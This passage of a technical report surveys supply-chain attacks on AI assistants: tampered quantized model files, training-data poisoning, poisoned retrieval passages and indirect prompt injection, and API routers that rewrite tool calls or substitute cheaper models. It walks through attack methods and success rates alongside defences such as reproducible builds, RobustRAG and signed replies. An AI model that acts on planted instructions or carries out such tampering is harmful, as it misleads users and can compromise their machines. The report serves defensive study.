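- The recipe sets how many bits each tensor gets.
- The calibration data is a file of statistics from running the model on sample text. It tells the converter which weights most need to stay accurate.
- The other components are the tokenizer, the chat template and the metadata.
- The build environment covers the version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

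The volunteer could sign Q, but that signature would only show who released it. A dishonest volunteer can alter the weights during conversion and still produce a valid signature. The developer's signature doesn't match Q, so to verify the conversion, someone has to repeat it and check whether it produces the same file.

Ordinary software can already be checked by rebuilding it. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when someone else rebuilds them. To see whether the same was possible for quantized models, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file. They checked whether each one gave access to the source weights and any calibration file, and whether it recorded the converter's version and build environment.

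None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information. For 148 of them, the source weights and calibration data were available, and only the record of version and environment was missing. That count may be too high, because it includes repositories where the only available source weights were the public weights of the named base model. Those would be the wrong weights if a volunteer had quantized a fine-tuned version. Only 111 repositories provided both the calibration data and their own full-precision copy.

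The zero was partly inevitable because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. The researchers therefore searched the model cards too, where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards listed the release of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, but none listed the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings.

A file with a missing record may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four Qwen models, eight files in all, from one publisher who discloses more than most. They tried this on the two main processor families, x86 (most PCs and servers) and arm64 (most phones and tablets, and newer Macs). They counted a rebuilt file as a match if the data in every tensor was identical.

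| Information used for the rebuild | Matches on x86 | Matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model card states | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The card and the exact recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The card, the exact recipe and contraction switched off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The exact recipe was missing because a label such as "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mixture of precisions, and this publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard. Rebuilding from the label alone therefore produces a different file, but the recipe can be read from the finished file, which lists the precision of every tensor. The same thing happened with an IBM Granite model that this publisher had quantized. In its 4-bit version, 263 of 363 tensors matched when rebuilt from the label alone, and all 363 matched when rebuilt with the recipe.

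With contraction, a processor calculates a × b + c in one step and rounds once, instead of taking two steps and rounding after each. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.3 + 0.13 gives 1.5 in two steps, because 1.43 becomes 1.4 and 1.53 becomes 1.5. In one step it gives 1.6, because the exact result is 1.56. The GGUF converter compares many possible scales for each group of weights, and a tiny difference in rounding can make it choose another scale and store different numbers. The standard x86 build of the recent releases did not use contraction, so the recipe alone was enough there.

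Only the 4-bit version of the largest model failed on both processors. Its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the machine that compiles it, and none of the six builds the researchers tried reproduced the file. The other two failures on arm64 were trivial, since each file had one tensor that stored zeros in a different but equivalent way.

These results help explain *EvoCache*'s finding that GGUF packages of the same model at the same setting almost never share a large file. Honest publishers use different recipes, calibration data and machines.

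Switching contraction off everywhere would remove one of these causes with almost no loss of quality. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three of four quantization types gave different results on the two processors by default, but all four matched with contraction off. Perplexity, measured for one model at one setting, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

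The calibration file is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and the same model, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The differences were tiny, but converting the model with the new file changed 141 of 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to provide the calibration file they used and include its hash in a signed manifest.

If publishers did all this, re-derivation would expose a volunteer who tampers with the weights during conversion, but not a developer who releases malicious weights, including ones designed to become harmful when quantized.

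### Approximate matches and spot checks

A verifier who doesn't know the build environment might accept a file that nearly matches the expected one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit file, nearly all of them very slightly. Liu and Tsai found that statistical tests could distinguish such harmless differences from tampering if the tampering was large or widespread. But when the verifier didn't know the environment, an attacker could make about two million small changes, just under 0.2% of the weights, without the tests detecting them.

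An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer of them. The researchers slightly altered the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The change did not show up in the statistics. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, so an approximate match is poor evidence that a file is safe.

Spot checks are another shortcut. GGUF's k-quants store weights in blocks of 256, so a verifier could rebuild k randomly chosen blocks and compare only those. If an attacker has changed a fraction f of the blocks, each check misses the tampering with probability 1 − f, and all of them miss it with probability:

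P(miss) = (1 − f)^k

For a 95% chance of detection, P(miss) must be at most 0.05, so the number of checks k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). If f is 0.1%, that is about 3,000 checks. For small f, k is close to 3/f.

Checking randomly chosen blocks works well when an attacker has changed many of them, but poorly when the attacker has changed only a few. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of detecting tampering, a verifier would need roughly 810,000 checks if 100 blocks were changed, and would have to check 95% of the file if only one was. Each check also requires the matching part of the original weights, W. If the developer published only a single hash for all of W, the verifier has to download the full 14 gigabytes before trusting any part of it, and it then makes more sense to repeat the whole conversion.

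The contractor can rely on others to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai propose that volunteers sign a manifest of everything that went into a conversion, and that independent rebuilders post their results to a public log from which nobody can delete a mismatch unnoticed. The contractor would look up the file's hash in that log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad file, as long as the conversion gives the same result on every machine that rebuilders use. Some conversion methods that run on graphics processors may never meet that condition, so Liu and Tsai suggest attestation by secure hardware for those methods.

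### Records and proofs of training data

Nobody can check the original weights in the same way, because repeating the pretraining of a large model is impractical. Users have to rely on what the developer recorded about the data.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each data source's exact version, origin and checksum, the number of tokens used from it, and every processing step. It also wants developers to protect the record of the proportions in which they mix their sources.

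The main decision in recording web text is how much detail to keep. Chuvakin asks whether a record should list whole datasets or individual items. A dataset's name is a weak record if the dataset is only a list of web addresses. A developer can instead save a copy of each page and hash it. A program can then combine the hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Publishing that last hash commits the developer to the entire collection. For a corpus of 260 million documents, the developer could later prove that the corpus included a particular document by revealing 28 other hashes.

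That would prove that the document was in the collection, not that the model learned from it. The developer could also have trained on other data and left it out of the tree. Proofs of training data are meant to close these gaps by connecting the data to the finished weights.

A verifier can check a model's provenance by repeating parts of its training. The developer keeps regular checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals, retrains from the checkpoint at the start of each with the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the checkpoint at the end. Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier may have to accept a near match, and the effect of a small amount of undeclared poisoned data could fall within that tolerance.

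Another way is to have the training system produce the record of what data it used. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that writes and signs a bill of materials as the model trains, so the developer does not fill it in afterwards. Erfan and colleagues also describe AICert, which uses security hardware to link dataset hashes to the resulting model. These methods can make it much harder to lie about the data, if the platform or hardware is sound.

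Provenance checks cannot show that the training data is clean. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested needed only 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, and even a perfect proof of training data would list all 250 among the legitimate inputs. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, about one in a million would be poisoned. By the formula for spot checks, a reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of including even one poisoned document, and would then have to recognize it.

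Once somebody has identified a poisoned page, a developer with detailed records can search for its hash and find out which models trained on it. An attacker can make this harder by varying the text in every copy, since each version then has its own hash.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Governments have so far concentrated on bills of materials. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA in the United States and the NCSC in the United Kingdom, issued *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7, 2026), voluntary guidance listing 48 fields that an AI bill of materials should contain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the agencies expect such bills to improve security if organizations combine them with "the right cybersecurity tools".

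Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list sets no minimum. They also find some fields, such as "security controls", too vague for different organizations to fill in consistently. They would start with a smaller set of fields that companies can supply now. This seems sensible, since few publishers on Hugging Face even name their datasets.

In July 2026, CISA and agencies from several other countries, but not the UK's NCSC, published guidance for all software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026), it replaces a 2021 version and adds fields for the hash algorithm, the licence, the tool that made the bill and a digital signature. The guidance leaves AI-specific fields to the G7 document. The signature can show that nobody has altered the bill, but the guidance does not cover checking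 whether the bill is accurate.

Re-derivation needs information that current standards don't require. Liu and Tsai examined the model signing specification, the CycloneDX ML-BOM and a draft internet standard for recording a model's history. None of them requires publishers to link the calibration data to the quantized file, or to describe the build environment well enough for someone else to recreate it.

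The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM for every product with digital elements that they sell in the EU. According to ENISA's summary, the SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, and manufacturers must show it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. The maintenance app's SBOM could therefore list the quantized file but omit the weights it came from, and the factory might never see the SBOM.

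Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. Annex IV requires technical documentation that covers the training data and its provenance, although Friedman and Leiserson note that the Act doesn't specifically require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

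These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery. An assistant that only advises technicians would probably not count as high-risk, but one that served as a safety component of a machine could.

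## Manipulating answers through retrieved documents

Even a model with a complete production record can give a wrong answer if someone has tampered with the documents that the app retrieves.

### How retrieval works

The app prepares the factory's documents in advance. It splits them into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of typically several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When the technician asks a question, the app does the following:

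1. It turns the question into a vector, q.
2. It compares q with the vector p of every passage.
3. It takes the k passages with the highest scores.
4. It puts them into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

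Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the question's vector was (3, 4), which has length 5. A manual page with the vector (5, 12), which has length 13, would score (3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 0.969.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question | Original rank | Rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page on the overload relay | (5, 12) | 0.969 | 1 | 2 |
| Old work order for the same pump | (4, 3) | 0.960 | 2 | 3 |
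| Supplier's note on shaft seals | (12, 5) | 0.862 | 3 | 4 |
| Planted service note | (8, 15) | 0.988 | – | 1 |

If k is 2, the model receives the manual page and the work order before the attack. The planted note then ranks first and displaces the work order, so the attacker both adds a false passage and removes a genuine one.

### What a poisoned passage has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for such an attack. If no planted passage reaches the top k, the model receives the same input as before and the attacker has no influence. A planted passage that does reach the top k must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. For a single passage, this gives:

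P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer, if retrieved)

The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would match it best but would contain no answer. The researchers therefore built each passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to state the false answer. The attacker needed to know the question, but not the other documents, the retriever or the model.

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three public datasets. For each question, they planted five passages in a collection of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, from which the system retrieved five. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2, attacks succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. For GPT-4 on one dataset, the success rate was 97% by this measure and 92% when the researchers read the replies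 themselves.

The attack worked less well when the planted passages contained only a copy of the question or only the false text. On Natural Questions, one of the datasets, copies of the question were always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. With the false text alone, 48% of the planted passages reached the top five retrieved results, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

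Five planted texts make up less than 0.0002% of even the smallest collection, yet they filled nearly all of the model's context, so a large collection offers little protection. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 paper on a rival attack, argues that PoisonedRAG works only if more planted texts than correct ones are retrieved.

Later measurements suggest this objection is overstated. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage per question and had Meta's Llama-3-8B answer from five retrieved passages. The attacker's answer appeared in 64 of 100 replies on Natural Questions, compared with 92 when they planted five. But some of these replies only mentioned the false answer, or rejected it. When another model judged whether the reply endorsed the false answer, the count for one planted passage fell from 64 to 42.

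### Newer models and realistic collections

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks on eight models, allowing the attacker a single document of at most 100 words. It used only questions that the system answered correctly without the attack. The table shows some of the results on Natural Questions, where an attack again counted as successful if the reply contained the false answer.

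| Model | PoisonedRAG with one passage | Strongest of the five attacks | Content of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 88% | The right answer and a reason to reject it |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 55% | The right answer and a reason to reject it |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 92% | An instruction to give the false answer |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | The false answer, presented as a recent update |
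| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | A tie between the update and the rejection |

Newer models were not steadily safer, and testing with only one attack would have understated the risk for most of them. The percentages probably overestimate how many users would be misled, because they include replies that mention the false answer in order to reject it.

Small models are vulnerable too. For *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) altered passages after retrieval and gave them to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than the tablet's model but compressed to the same precision. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. These figures measure only the second condition, because the altered passages were already in the prompt.

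Getting poisoned text into the prompt is harder in real applications than in many experiments, because applications split long documents into chunks and many use a reranker, a model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and re-sorts the candidates. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that with small chunks, the best chunk from three older attacks kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question, too little for a reranker to select it reliably. An attack designed for chunking kept 81%, so splitting documents offers less protection against attackers who prepare for it.

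The attacker also doesn't need the technician's exact wording. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which two random words from a long question were enough to get a planted document into the results 39.5% of the time. A filter that rejected documents with too much overlap removed those that copied the whole question, but could sharply reduce the quality of ordinary search results.

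On the open web, an attacker can add a comment to a page that search tools already use. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report. These agents kept returning to the same Reddit threads and other pages that the public can edit. The researchers altered search results before the agent received them and did not change any real pages. Adding as few as 13 words to one page could be enough for the attack to work. The altered text reached the agent in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the product or business it promoted. Multiplying these figures gives a mention in roughly 22–39% of all runs. Excluding pages with user-written content stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

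Tests on the live web show that such manipulation sometimes works. According to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*, a reporter invented a hot-dog-eating contest and wrote a blog post naming himself its champion, and leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four search tools in an experiment cited an invented concept within a week, but most posts on other topics had no such effect. An invented subject is probably the easiest case, because no genuine pages compete with the false one.

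### False content and hidden instructions

A planted service note could contain misinformation, such as a false overload setting, or an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction to order a new pump.

Prompt injection and misinformation call for different defences. Against injection, developers can mark retrieved text as data or train the model not to follow commands in it, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) does. But the model is still supposed to take facts from that text, so these defences don't stop false claims. Defences against misinformation compare passages with each other or with the model's existing knowledge, and may miss a command that contradicts neither.

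InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of retrieved text, while TrustRAG filters out passages that conflict with other evidence. Zhurekbay and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions show the difference between the two.

| Planted passage | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 86% | 25% | 75% |
| Right answer and a reason to reject it | 84% | 46% | 48% |
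| False answer presented as an update | 79% | 41% | 66% |

The sceptical prompt worked best against the instruction, while TrustRAG had little effect on it. But such prompts are not dependable. In Dahal and Xiong's experiments on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, a prompt with a different warning about unreliable evidence raised the share of replies endorsing the false answer from 35% to 61%.

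Some injections are harder to recognize because they alter part of the agent's task instead of replacing it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that a defence called Spotlight reduced their success rate only from 23.2% to 22.1% with DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Published success rates for injection vary widely, partly because studies measure success differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and an attempt counted only if it also met rules for concealing the attack. Even at these rates, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) instead reports how many models were vulnerable.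 When agents had access to a terminal, 15 of 18 models ran malicious software after reading a planted document.

### A defence with a guarantee

Detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores can fail when an attacker plants more passages. Dahal and Xiong set two detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each caught 59 of the 60 replies containing the attacker's answer. With five, neither caught any of the 96 such replies, probably because no genuine passages remained to compare with the planted ones.

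Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed RobustRAG, which can guarantee some answers against a limited number of bad passages, whatever those passages contain. It keeps the passages from influencing one another:

1. The model answers the question separately from each of the k retrieved passages, or says that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
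3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers.
4. The model answers the question again from those keywords, without seeing any passages.

The guarantee is easiest to derive for a multiple-choice question, where the system simply chooses the answer with the most votes. If k′ of the k passages are bad, they can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The correct answer therefore wins if, among the good passages alone:

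votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

If one of ten passages is bad, a lead of five votes to three among the good passages is safe, but five to four is not, because the lead must exceed the number of bad passages. With k′ bad passages out of k, the lead can be at most k − k′, so a guarantee requires k − k′ > k′, or k′ < k/2. For ten passages, the guarantee can hold with at most four bad ones, and only if the good passages almost all agree. For written answers, the researchers work out every set of keywords that the attacker could cause the program to keep, and certify a question only if the worst resulting answer is still correct.

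In tests with Mistral-7B and ten passages per question, the method answered 71% of short questions about recent news correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. With one bad passage among the ten, the guarantee covered only 38% of questions. Biographies, which require longer answers, scored 64.8 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 78.4 for ordinary retrieval, and had a guaranteed score of 46.6. The method needs eleven model calls instead of one, but answers took only 1.6 to 3.7 times as long because ten of the calls read just one passage each.

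RobustRAG also reduced the success of actual attacks, although less when a question required several passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it with six models against five attacks, which still succeeded 6–21% of the time on Natural Questions and 9–44% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages. RobustRAG reads each passage separately, which makes it hard to combine facts, and Xiang and colleagues left questions that require this to future work.

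The guarantee depends on how many of the retrieved passages are malicious, so a single author can defeat it by getting five notes into the top ten. The contractor should therefore also limit how many passages can come from one source.

### Removing the poison and tracing it

Unlike poisoned training data, a planted document takes effect as soon as the app indexes it, and the contractor can remove it without retraining the model.

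In a test by Dahal and Xiong, five planted passages per question changed 90 of 100 answers on Natural Questions to the attacker's answer. When they deleted those passages and ran the model again, 87 of the 90 changed back. They did not replace the deleted passages. A real app would retrieve genuine ones instead, which might correct some of the other three answers.

A bad answer is also easier to trace. If the app records which passages it used, an investigator can remove them one at a time and see when the false answer disappears. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to the characters within a passage that caused the answer. The app needs to save the text it retrieved, or at least a hash of it, because an attacker can restore the original page afterwards. The contractor may only be able to block a public web page, not delete it.

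Deleting the document may not be enough if the assistant keeps notes between conversations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) warns that a retrieved document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. The contractor would have to find and delete the false memory too, and cancel any orders the assistant had placed because of it.

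## Altered replies and substituted models between provider and user

When the factory tablet sends a hard question to the cloud, the reply returns through an API router, which can change it. The technician can therefore get a false answer even if the retrieved documents, the model and the provider are all sound.

### Why a router can change a tool call unnoticed

The tablet's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider and can read everything the tablet and the provider send each other. It must read some of that text, such as the model's name, to route the request.

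A request may pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on router security, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that hosts the model. Each of them can read and change the traffic, but the developer configures only the first and cannot see the rest.

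*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) represents a reply as r = (x, c), where x is the text for the user and c is the tool call. Altering c is more dangerous than altering x because the agent's software runs the call immediately, with whatever permissions the agent has. The software checks only that the call has a valid format, so it will run any well-formed call an attacker substitutes.

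The router can leave the explanation x unchanged so that it looks innocent on screen, or have the same model reword it to fit the new call. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the router alters the reply after the model has finished it.

### Malicious routers on the market

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router on an isolated machine, executed every tool call it returned and watched what happened. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package controlled by an attacker.

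The researchers also let the routers see planted login details for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS login | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. Two of the free routers hid their attacks, and a short test would have missed both. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking for approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so the nine found are a minimum for this sample.

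These figures describe a market in cheap, resold access. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, so it gives no rate for large commercial routers such as OpenRouter or cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock. The paid figure is imprecise even for the market studied. If the 28 paid routers were a random sample, finding one malicious router would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 18% for the true rate.

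Mainstream router software has also had security failures. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router, that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. In August, LiteLLM's developers fixed and then disclosed a flaw that let any logged-in user make a router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

A benign router can also pass traffic to a malicious one. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys and set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Strangers used the leaked key to process 100 million tokens and sent about 2 billion through the decoys. The decoy traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could have taken over the users' machines with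 a simple rewritten command.

### What agents do with altered tool calls

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, a July 2026 study, tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) carry out what malicious routers send. The researchers recorded normal runs on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed the recorded replies, tampering with one in each run. They tried 400 handwritten malicious tool calls on each task, making 1,200 runs per configuration.

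The researchers altered replies in four ways, from crude to subtle. They replaced the whole reply, added a malicious call to the original reply, rewrote the explanation to match the call, or had the model generate a new reply around the call. No agent blocked any malicious call in any of the four conditions.

Stricter built-in settings didn't help either. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to only read files, but it enforces this limit through instructions to the model, so a call inserted by the router bypasses it. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but they sent those requests through the same router.

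The study left out settings in which a person approves each action, so its result applies to agents that work unattended. A careful user might have stopped some of the calls, but would have had few other signs of trouble, because tampering lowered the task completion rate by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points in a comparison of four models.

Passing ordinary software tests does not reliably show that code is safe. Luo and colleagues altered bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework, to introduce a security weakness. Of the altered fixes, 69.0% failed a hidden security test, compared with 10.5% without tampering, and 51.7% passed the project's ordinary tests. Since 69.0% and 51.7% add up to 120.7%, at least 20.7% of the altered fixes must have passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the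 ordinary tests contained the weakness.

A coding agent can run almost any command on its user's machine, so these experiments show close to the worst case. The maintenance assistant's tools only look up spare parts and open work orders, so a router could make it order the wrong part but could not use those tools to install a program.

### Unofficial services and substituted models

A router or reseller can also leave the reply unaltered but send the question to a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models, often in countries the official provider doesn't serve, and don't document where the replies come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the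 17 services.

They tested eight models in depth on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three unofficial ones.

To find out which models were answering, Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. It sends a fixed set of questions chosen because different models answer them differently, and turns the answers into a vector a. It then measures the distance from a to a stored vector b for each known model:

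d(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

The known model with the smallest distance is the match. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at a distance more than 25% greater than the official service's. One service sold GPT-4o-mini, but its answers best matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model, but their answers matched DeepSeek's cheaper non-reasoning model.

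### Why a match is evidence and not proof

LLMmap can only match a model to one in its database. At two services, the supposed GPT-5 was closest to GLM-4-9B, another small open model, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, whereas the official GPT-5 was only 13.1 from its own reference. The services may have been using GLM-4-9B or a model missing from the database.

When the researchers tested the tool on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running, it wrongly flagged endpoints running the claimed model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. If all 24 commercial endpoints had been running the models they claimed, a 3% error rate would have produced about one false alarm, so the 11 failures are very unlikely to all be errors, though any one of them could be. In four of the 11, the match was a larger or newer model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place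 of GPT-5-mini, which makes little sense as a way to save money.

The MedQA result is also not clear evidence of substitution. The fingerprint correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, although one match was unusually distant. Different settings or an unreliable service could lower a score without any change of model, and the study does not establish the cause. Either way, a customer who relied on the medical answers would have been badly served.

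Subtler substitutions are much harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods on the substitution that would most tempt a provider, replacing a model with a quantized copy of itself. Earlier work had trained classifiers that distinguished different models' writing with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized copies, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

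Asking a model to identify itself also works poorly. Models can often give their family name but not their size or precision, and an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" can make another model give a false name.

A statistical method called model equality testing compares many replies from the service with replies from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether they differ by more than chance. For smaller models, it usually detected quantization in only about 5% of trials, which is also how often it was set to flag an honest provider by mistake. It did better on larger models, but a provider can weaken it by substituting only some of the replies. If a share p of requests goes to the advertised model, the customer sees a mixture:

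P(mixed) = p × P(advertised) + (1 − p) × P(substitute)

The closer p is to 1, the more replies a customer needs to notice the difference. A provider could also recognize common test questions and send only those to the real model, so passing a fingerprint test doesn't prove that the provider is honest either.

Examining the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, or checking the tokens against a reference copy of the model, is a stronger test than examining the text alone. But some providers don't reveal these probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's service gave them for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic's gave none.

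### Checks on the user's device

The contractor can add some protection without help from the router or the provider. A policy gate, for instance, blocks commands that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted packages. Liu and colleagues tested a gate on artificial examples. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones. The gate stopped none when the attacker used an approved website or a script already on the machine.

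A similar list did worse in the July 2026 study, stopping only 31–44% of malicious calls. The study's examples were more varied, and many, such as edits that add a bug to a file, involve no website or package that a list could catch. The researchers also had a second language model review each call over a direct connection that avoided the router. These models stopped 39–64% of malicious calls, depending on the model and on how the router had altered the reply. Between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless.

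A log of requests and replies lets the contractor find out after an attack which sessions passed through a bad router and which passwords to change, but it doesn't prevent the attack. The log has to be stored where the router's operator cannot reach it.

None of these checks can compare the reply with what the provider sent or stop a router from copying secrets. The contractor should therefore keep passwords out of prompts and documents and require the technician's approval before the assistant opens a work order.

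### Replies signed by the provider

If the provider signed its replies, the tablet could detect a change. Signing the raw bytes would cause false alarms, because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing. Luo and colleagues designed a system called sign-c that signs only the parts an agent acts on:

1. The provider's software reduces the tool calls c to a standard form, κ(c), that stays the same when a router merely reformats the reply. It includes the field that tells the agent why the model stopped.
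2. The software signs a record b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩, where s is the session, t is the turn, q is the user's request and H is a hash function.
3. A small program next to the agent rebuilds b from the request it sent and the reply it received. It lets the agent act only if the record matches and the signature is valid.

The session and turn numbers prevent a router from reusing an old reply. A router could still strip the signature and make it look as if the provider doesn't sign replies, so the local program has to know in advance which providers do. It must also get their public keys through a channel that the router doesn't control.

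In tests, sign-c rejected every altered call and accepted all 694 unaltered replies. It added about 3 milliseconds, while the model typically took 17.8 seconds to answer. The tests covered changes to field order and spacing, but not replies that a router reassembles from a stream or converts between providers' formats, either of which could cause false alarms.

The main limitation for the technician is that sign-c doesn't sign ordinary text, so a router could still change the overload setting in a written answer. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a signature over the exact bytes of the whole reply, together with the model's name, the time and a random number chosen by the user's software. This would protect the written answer, but any reformatting in transit would invalidate the signature. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard.

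A signature also can't prove which model ran because, as Flores points out, a provider can sign a false model name. The customer would at least have a signed record of the false claim, which the provider could not later deny making.

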